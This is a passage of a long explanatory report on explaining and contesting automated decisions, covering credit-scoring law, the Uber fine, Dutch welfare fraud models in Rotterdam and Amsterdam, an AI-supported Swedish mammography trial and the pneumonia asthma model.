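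The argument is sound, but it concerns what is needed to overturn a decision. Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review. The German applicant would clearly meet that standard. Someone who has just been refused usually wants a human to look at the decision again, so the lower standard seems more useful for judging explanations, as long as the review is a real one.

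### Evidence that does justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade lenders to change a decision by their own standards.

A refusal may rest on incorrect data. If the applicant proves that a missed payment on her record is not hers, and the model accepts her once it is removed, a lender who trusts the model has no reason to maintain the refusal. To find such errors, applicants need to see the data held about them. They also need to be able to try other values in the model to see which errors affect the decision.

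Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start the process, and other choices would have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some individuals differently. Suppose a lender trains ten such models, and six refuse the applicant while four accept her. Either the six or the four are wrong, depending on whether she deserves the loan, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This is a strong reason to have a person examine her case. But this minimum can never exceed 50%, because the minority is never more than half, so it cannot by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement looks like weaker grounds for reversal than a proven error in the data.

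The last kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. When software flags an essay for cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts. The applicant might show that she has just signed a permanent contract with a new employer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender who makes the best use of the information it has will not make more mistakes on average when it has more information. In practice, though, the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so someone has to decide how much it should count, and the applicant has to convince them.

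Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three. The case is good for incorrect data, which the right of access covers, and for new evidence, which people can submit when they express their point of view. A right to hear about disagreement between models depends on a broad reading of "explanation" and on the duty in recital 71 to minimise errors. They accept that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive, and that letting people query a model may expose business secrets. They reply that it may be questionable for a lender to automate decisions it cannot help people contest.

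### Who chooses the counterfactual

Counterfactuals are better at exposing reasons that a decision should not depend on. A rejected applicant who learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has enough to demand a new decision, even if many other changes would also have led to an interview. Huang and Grote contrast contesting a decision in this way with recourse, which means helping people get a better result next time. One explanation will rarely serve both purposes, because recourse requires counterfactuals about things people can change, such as their savings, while contesting a past decision often requires counterfactuals about things they cannot change, such as their race or age.

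The organisation that made the decision usually chooses which counterfactual to provide, and it has little reason to pick one that could be used against it. It could hardly provide them all, because a full check has to cover changes to several characteristics together as well as to each one alone. For example, a model might reject a black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but not as a white man. Two such characteristics give three combinations to test, five give 31, and ten give 1,023.

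Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Many people would not know what to ask, so they also suggest providing case workers with legal and technical knowledge, similar to those who help people apply for public assistance. The proposal would remove much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which is that they are cheap and easy to understand. But it addresses the main weakness in the Court's suggestion, which is that the agency decides which variations in the data to tell CK about.

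### Justification in place of explanation

Górski thinks technical explanations are wrong for consumers because developers designed them to help other developers find faults in a model. People expect a judge to state the facts, cite the law and show how the conclusion follows, not to describe which neurons fired. Górski argues that a lender should explain its decisions in the same way a judge does. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert decided the case, and a bank should not be able to explain a refusal simply by saying that a credit agency decided it.

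In the invented example, the bank might justify the refusal by saying that the applicant missed a payment to a particular furniture shop in March, and that its rules treat a missed payment in the past year as a sign of risk unless the applicant has a high income. This justification would be more useful to her than any of the three methods, because she could recognise if the claim about the payment was false and could dispute the rule.

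However, the value of a justification depends on how closely it reflects the real decision. A bank could use an opaque model to make the decision and then give respectable reasons that had no influence on the result. People have a similar fear about language models' descriptions of their own reasoning. CK had already received an account that did not match her refusal. Busuioc and her colleagues' warning about explanations that outsiders cannot check also applies here.

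Explanation methods can help with this comparison. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) defend them as a source of accurate material that a company can adapt for its customers. They rated ten methods on properties that they think the EU's AI Act requires when someone asks about a decision. The explanation should include the inputs that influenced the result and no others, change little when the data change slightly, and be short. SHAP came first with 0.8 out of 1. By the same formula, LIME gets 0.4, mainly because it uses random variations of the data, which can produce different explanations for the same person. The counterfactual method in the comparison did well on brevity but was also unstable.

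The researchers set these scores using their own judgement, revising initial estimates from ChatGPT, and they say that a high score does not prove compliance with the law. The ranking measures only how accurately a method describes the model. SHAP would accurately show that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 12 points compared with the average, even though the payment was not hers. Technical methods can show that a bank's stated reasons match its calculation, but people still need their data and a human reviewer to show that the decision was wrong.

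### Article 86 and the new credit directive

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems on a list in the Act, which includes credit scoring. The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result.

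Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Górski concludes that it will not apply to credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is more specific. The start date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those on the list. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from most of those duties, so its date may not have moved with them.

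The Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower threshold than the GDPR, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also express their own view. The directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An agency that scored people on age, address and sex, weighted equally, would find this requirement hard to meet.

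CK would probably gain little from the directive, since paying monthly for a phone service does not normally count as credit. She would still depend on the GDPR and the ruling in her case. The directive is clearly better for people who apply for loans, because they no longer have to prove that a computer decided alone. But its wording on what an explanation must contain closely resembles the GDPR's, so courts will probably look to CK's case when they interpret it.

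### The Uber fine

These rights do little for people if companies can ignore them without consequences. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber about 825 million euros over automated decisions about its drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts, sometimes permanently, without a human checking for mistakes, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). For a driver who earns a living through the app, a suspension can be far more serious than being refused a phone contract.

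The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had violated Articles 13 and 22, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. Article 13 requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. The Dutch authority handled the case for the whole EU because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

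The fine is large enough that it should make other companies take Article 22 more seriously, but it came late. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that the suspensions took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved. A fine does not give drivers reasons for their suspensions or reopen their accounts, so drivers who want either still have to pursue their own cases, as CK did.

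## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: what full access revealed

An explanation of a single decision, like the one CK was owed, can't show whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Two Dutch cities gave journalists enough access to investigate this in models that select welfare recipients for fraud checks. A few years earlier, the national government had kept a similar system so secret that a court struck down the law behind it.

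### The secret risk model in the SyRI case

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and it was hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). If the records looked suspicious, the ministry could file a "risk report" that marked someone as worth investigating. It could keep the report for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

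Civil rights groups, two writers and a trade union federation challenged the law. The government's lawyers said that the model gave points for each warning sign, that less probable signs earned more points, and that anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. They would not disclose the signs or how the ministry had validated the model, because people could then adjust their behaviour. They described the model as a simple decision tree, while the claimants suspected it used advanced machine learning. The judges said they could not check who was right.

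Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only as far as necessary. The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data. But people could not defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the model worked, and nobody could verify that it did not discriminate. The risk of discrimination was real, since the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court also objected to the amount of data and the lack of an independent review before each project. It held that the law did not strike a fair balance and had no binding effect.

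Unlike the Spanish Supreme Court, the judges did not order the government to release anything. They also left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for the secrecy, so confidential inspection by an independent body might have been enough. The government had some reason to fear that people would game the system, but it had already published several examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that grows very quickly. It could presumably have disclosed more without helping fraudsters.

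### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a fraud model that the consultancy Accenture had helped to build, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, according to the Pulitzer Center, a US organisation that supports journalism. The Pulitzer Center also reports that the city paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results.

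*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining Rotterdam's welfare fraud system. The city first released the code it had used to train the model, a list of inputs ranked by importance, and its own performance tests. It released the trained model after months of sometimes contentious negotiation. Lighthouse contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this level of access.

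Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and instead sent the journalists charts of each input. By mistake, the file also contained the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the records. The journalists kept them until publication because they considered the analysis in the public interest. Without these records, their test data would have been much less realistic. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

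Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combined 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether they are female. The result of each test determines which test comes next, and the last result determines the number the tree produces. The training program builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model added up the numbers from all the trees and scaled the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

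A single decision tree is easy to follow, but the model had 315 inputs, and a different answer to one question could send a person down a different path in many trees at once. The inputs included age, gender, relationships, financial problems and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. They did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to the Pulitzer Center, but about 20 concerned language.

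### Changing one characteristic at a time

To isolate the effect of gender on the model's scores, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They listed everyone as a man in the first and as a woman in the second, and left the other inputs unchanged. A 45-year-old father with good Dutch, for example, appeared once as himself and once as an otherwise identical woman, so any difference between the two scores could come only from gender. Comparing the average scores of men and women would not have isolated this effect, because the two groups also differ in age, language skills and many other ways.

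They did this for all 315 inputs and, like the city, counted the top 10% of scores as high risk. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in this group, and people who struggled with Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people who spoke it well. Age had the largest effect of any single input. Changing only a person's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher.

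In the unaltered records, parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest. When the journalists changed every record to show a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship. Women scored on average 0.01 higher than men in the unaltered records, but almost 0.02 higher when the journalists changed only gender, so something else in women's files, perhaps better Dutch, partly offset the effect of gender.

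The journalists then built fictional profiles by setting several characteristics at once. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

Such tests have limits. Changing one entry can produce a very rare kind of person, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and the model's score for that person means little. Rotterdam also retrained the model every year, so earlier versions may have behaved differently. Most seriously, the city had withheld the outcomes of the past investigations, so Braun and colleagues could show that young people scored higher, but not whether they had broken the rules more often or whether the model was wrong about them more often. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

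The city's documents showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of checks that found an irregularity, the model would have raised that share to about 32%, and more than two thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

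Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first decision so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more real errors. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

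The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, though the council still stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the project.

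### How Smart Check added up its inputs

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. Like Rotterdam's model, it consists of many small trees that correct each other's errors, but during training each tree may use only one input. All the trees that concern addresses can therefore be merged into a single curve, which shows how many points an applicant gets for one address, two addresses and so on. The model does the same for every other input and adds the results:

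total = starting value + points for input 1 + … + points for input 15

Some versions add further terms for pairs of inputs. A standard formula then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

In an invented example, the starting value is −0.4. An applicant gets 0.5 for having received benefits before, −0.2 for her savings and 0.6 for having three registered addresses, and her other 12 inputs cancel out. Her total is 0.5, which gives a score of about 0.62. Smart Check flagged every application above 0.56, so hers goes to an investigator. If two of the addresses were clerical errors and a single address is worth 0.1, her total falls to 0 and her score to 0.50, and the caseworker handles her application as usual.

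In Rotterdam's model, the effect of an extra address could depend on the applicant's age, language and relationship. An extra address in an additive model adds the same number of points for everyone, so a caseworker can read the reasons for a score from the list of points.

### The bias test and the correction

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. There are several ways to measure whether the mistakes fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

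| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse by the first three measures, but treated Dutch people worse by the last, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. As in the dispute over COMPAS, the measures conflicted, so the city had to choose one. It chose the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

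The difference was even larger by type of nationality. Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

The developers corrected the model by giving some past cases more weight in training than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom had made serious errors, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom had. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 serious errors. The weights are swapped for people without serious errors, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, so both groups also have 50 of those. Using other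 inputs as a substitute for nationality then doesn't improve the model's predictions in training.

This worked on the test data, where the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not tested for this, and Lighthouse Reports found it later. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic would not guarantee fairness to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

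### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the national register. The model increased the number of people sent to investigators and was no better than caseworkers at identifying those who warranted investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

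The model flagged so many applications because its cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had been worth investigating. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the cut-off was too low for ordinary applications, and raising it would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may be partly chance, since 1,600 applications leave rather few wrong flags in each group. The correction may also have fitted the old cases too closely.

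The project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own measurements had shown that they were biased against women and Dutch people.

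### What the model shows that the code does not

Unlike BOSCO's code, which contained the rules for a decision, Rotterdam's contained only the instructions for training the model. The journalists learned from it that the city had used boosted trees, and from the accompanying list that age was by far the most important input. They needed the trained model to find out whether a high age raised or lowered the score.

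The code contained a test for whether people of a certain age, gender or district were over-represented among those with high scores. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had not used this test, although it said that similar internal assessments had led it to suspend the model. Someone who read only the code might have assumed that the city checked for over-representation regularly.

The training data revealed a problem that was not visible in the model itself. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. For the group it scored highest, the model had therefore learned the effect of age, its most important input, from a few dozen cases.

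Smart Check's interpretability was not enough either. Its curves would show how many points an applicant got for a second address, but not that people with non-Western nationalities would be wrongly flagged almost twice as often. That disparity depends on who has several addresses and what investigators find when they check. Because privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing such records, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the newsroom knows of. It protects applicants' privacy, but outsiders have to trust the officials, who could not exactly reproduce some of the city's own earlier results.

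This access cannot show whether the past investigations were reliable. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups have made an error. Investigators visit the homes of the first group and find every error, but only read the paperwork of the second and find half. The recorded error rates are then 20% for the first group and 10% for the second, and a model trained on these records will treat the first group as twice as risky. The code, the model and the data would look the same if the first group really made twice as many errors.

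Both cities had reason to worry about this. Rotterdam's data came partly from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Amsterdam admitted that its staff had to judge subjectively which past cases had been worth investigating. The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of people, all in the same way, and compare the results with the model's scores. This is expensive and means investigating many people whom nobody suspects.

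### Seeing a system and being able to change it

*Seeing Without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticised the ideal of transparency on the grounds that seeing a system does not bring the power to change it. Amsterdam looks like a counterexample. The city shared its model with journalists, entered it in a public register and informed the council, and within a year it cancelled the project.

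However, the people who first saw the plan and objected to it could not stop it. The Participation Council could only advise. Members of the city council learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, and one felt they were "being informed" rather than asked. The official who ended the pilot was already in charge of it. Openness probably influenced him, since he expected criticism if the results came out. But openness worked because he had to answer to elected politicians.

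Amsterdam's caseworkers are better evidence for Ananny and Crawford's argument. The city has known since its first tests that caseworkers wrongly flag some groups more than others. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. SyRI also shows that people can sometimes change a system without seeing it. The claimants never saw the risk model, but they had a right to go to court, and the secrecy helped them win.

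### Public algorithm registers

An algorithm register is meant to give the public basic access without a records request or a lawsuit. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a national register where public bodies can describe the algorithms they use. It had 1,074 entries in September 2025, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch cities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

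Participation in the register is voluntary. Amsterdam had 66 entries, Almere one, and Breda and Nijmegen none. Rotterdam had 18, although its own audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city. Breda had combined data to search for fraud in poor neighbourhoods and then visited people's homes, although it knew it had no legal basis for this. Bagchi found that some cities register their parking checks while others with the same technology do not, because each city decides for itself what is risky enough to include.

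National bodies are slowly catching up in registering their algorithms. Ministries promised to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a letter from the Dutch government. When the government reported on progress in 2025, the tax administration had 84 algorithms in the next category, those with a significant effect on people, and had published 35 entries. The agency that pays childcare and other allowances did not plan to finish until 2026. Its entries are among those the public most needs, because an algorithm played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

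Making registration compulsory would close some of these gaps. British central government departments have had to publish similar records since 2024, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The EU's AI Act will also require registration of high-risk systems once its postponed rules for those systems take effect.

Even a complete register would be of limited use if its entries contained too little information. A government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, shows that Rotterdam's fraud model was in the city's own register by March 2022. A year later, journalists needed the model file and the training data to measure which groups scored higher. Bagchi also needed more than the register and requested the cities' risk assessments under freedom-of-information law. Eight of the ten cities missed the legal deadline for a reply.

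Entries can also go out of date. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot. It lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do. It omits the pilot's results, which contradicted both claims.

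## Breast-cancer screening: approving an unexplained system on trial results

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because it did badly in a pilot, even though staff could read every curve in the model. In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, the AI was a black box but performed well enough that the researchers think clinics could adopt it. The trial is good evidence that test results can sometimes replace an explanation.

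### How the AI sorted the images

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend, but many countries are short of radiologists. Even two radiologists miss some cancers, which doctors discover before the next screening. These interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

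*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which, between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to a procedure supported by AI. The AI was Transpara, a neural network from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which does not share the source code.

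1. Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. The company had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists looked at the images without the marks first and then switched them on.
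4. Transpara flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists read every image and made every decision to clear a woman or call her back. They could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

The scores separated higher-risk from lower-risk women well. A 2023 interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, covered the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found 208 of the group's 244 cancers among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or one for every 14 women. They found six among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000, so a second reading of those images would seldom have found anything.

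### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They followed the women for two years to count the interval cancers. The table combines their figures with those of Hernström and colleagues. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

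| | With AI | Without AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% | No (p = 0.08) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% | No (p = 0.92) |
| Women with cancer, among those called back | 30.5% | 25.5% | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.03) |
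| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | Not tested |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved or establish whether the saving covers the price of the software.

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed, by a narrow margin, that any increase was within the accepted limit, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The news site ecancer overstated the result when it reported, in *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

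Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and about 82 interval cancers, so its sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Sensitivity can rise even if no patient benefits. If the 76 extra cancers found in the AI group would never have caused harm, and that group had had about 93 interval cancers like the other group, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

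The types of cancer found suggest that at least some of the extra detection was useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and the lowest-risk type of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the grade that usually grows most slowly (100 compared with 67). Later screening rounds should show whether women in the AI group have fewer advanced cancers.

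Studies elsewhere have found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The share of women called back was about the same in both groups. The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Medicine without mechanisms

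In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should not insist on explanations from AI. People expect experts to explain their advice because experts in some fields can. An engineer can say why a bridge will hold, because engineers know the forces and materials involved and can calculate their effects. Doctors know far less about the causes they work with, but they had good reason to use aspirin and lithium because the drugs worked. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

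London also thinks that explanations can do harm when people trust them more than tests. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to a patient, but clinical trials showed that it was wrong. Many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed.

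On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss some illnesses that the better model would have found. London called a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He still wanted regulators to approve AI only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it against existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

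The Swedish trial comes close to meeting these conditions. If its results held at another clinic, rejecting Transpara for being a black box would mean finding about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women and needing nearly twice as many readings.

### Is it a double standard?

Human experts' decisions are also hard to explain. A radiologist may sense that a shadow looks wrong and be unable to say why, and the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be the real ones. London described clinical judgement as a network in the doctor's head that others cannot inspect. If patients accept unexplained decisions from doctors, it seems unfair to reject a machine because its decisions are unexplained, especially when the machine is more accurate.

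*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that, for questions such as whether a treatment will work, people need to know only whether an automated tool makes fewer mistakes than unaided humans and how those mistakes are spread across different groups. On this view, they do not need to know how the tool works or why it gave a particular answer.

People who defend a double standard can point to real differences. Radiologists differ in their weaknesses, so a second reader often catches what the first one missed, but a fault in a program affects every clinic that uses it. Doctors also have general knowledge that rules out absurd conclusions, and colleagues can question them until they find a mistake. Developers can choose to build a model that is easier to understand, which isn't possible with a radiologist's brain.

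These differences are a good reason to demand more evidence for machines, but trial results can sometimes take the place of an explanation. A trial with 100,000 women is a much stricter test than any radiologist has to pass, and it can reveal a common fault even if nobody understands the cause. The point about absurd conclusions is harder to answer, because a model can reach one and still score well on an ordinary test.

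### The model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate. On one set of data, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it rated the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, did so 77% of the time.

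A less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also noticed breathing problems and sought help sooner. The model could not infer from records of asthma and survival that treatment explained the connection.

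Ordinary accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with records it has not seen, but those records come from patients who were treated in the same way as the patients in its training data. In an invented example, 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. The model predicts 5%, which matches the test records, so the prediction counts as correct. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, and sends these patients home because their predicted risk is low, 20% of them die. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the 5% estimate look more certain without correcting the error.

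The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they did not know what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnant women were safe to send home, because they too received extra care. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, the same kind as Smart Check, on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the team had not noticed in the 1990s. An expert could set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it. The additive model ranked 85.7% of pairs correctly, slightly more than two opaque methods (84.6% and 84.9%).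 Caruana considers it as accurate as the old neural networks.

London replied that the model in this example correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose. Caruana partly agrees, and notes that an insurer setting aside money for future treatment would want the pattern left in. But somebody has to notice that the model is being used for the wrong purpose. A randomised trial of the admission policy might have revealed the problem, but only after some asthma patients had gone home and died, and it might have missed the problem if few asthma patients took part. A doctor who read the rule could see the danger before anyone was harmed.

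A readable model protects patients only if someone recognises a strange pattern and knows why it is there. The effect of asthma was easy to question, but Caruana and colleagues also found that risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, and they could only guess why. An expert who corrected everything that looked odd might remove real patterns.

Mammography is less exposed to this kind of error. Laboratory tests on tissue confirm whether a woman called back has cancer, and her treatment starts after the X-ray, so it cannot change what the image shows. The trial also tested Transpara in the job it was meant to do. A readable model was the better choice for pneumonia, where there were 46 inputs such as age and blood pressure, but a trial is a reasonable substitute for a readable model when the inputs are images.

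### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A radiologist who overrules the AI needs some way to tell when it is wrong. Transpara's marks are a limited form of explanation, because they show which spot looked suspicious but not why. If the spot is a harmless deposit of calcium, the radiologist can recognise and dismiss it. But a mark can make a false alarm more convincing by drawing attention to something that would otherwise have seemed normal. Relying too much on a machine in this way is called automation bias.

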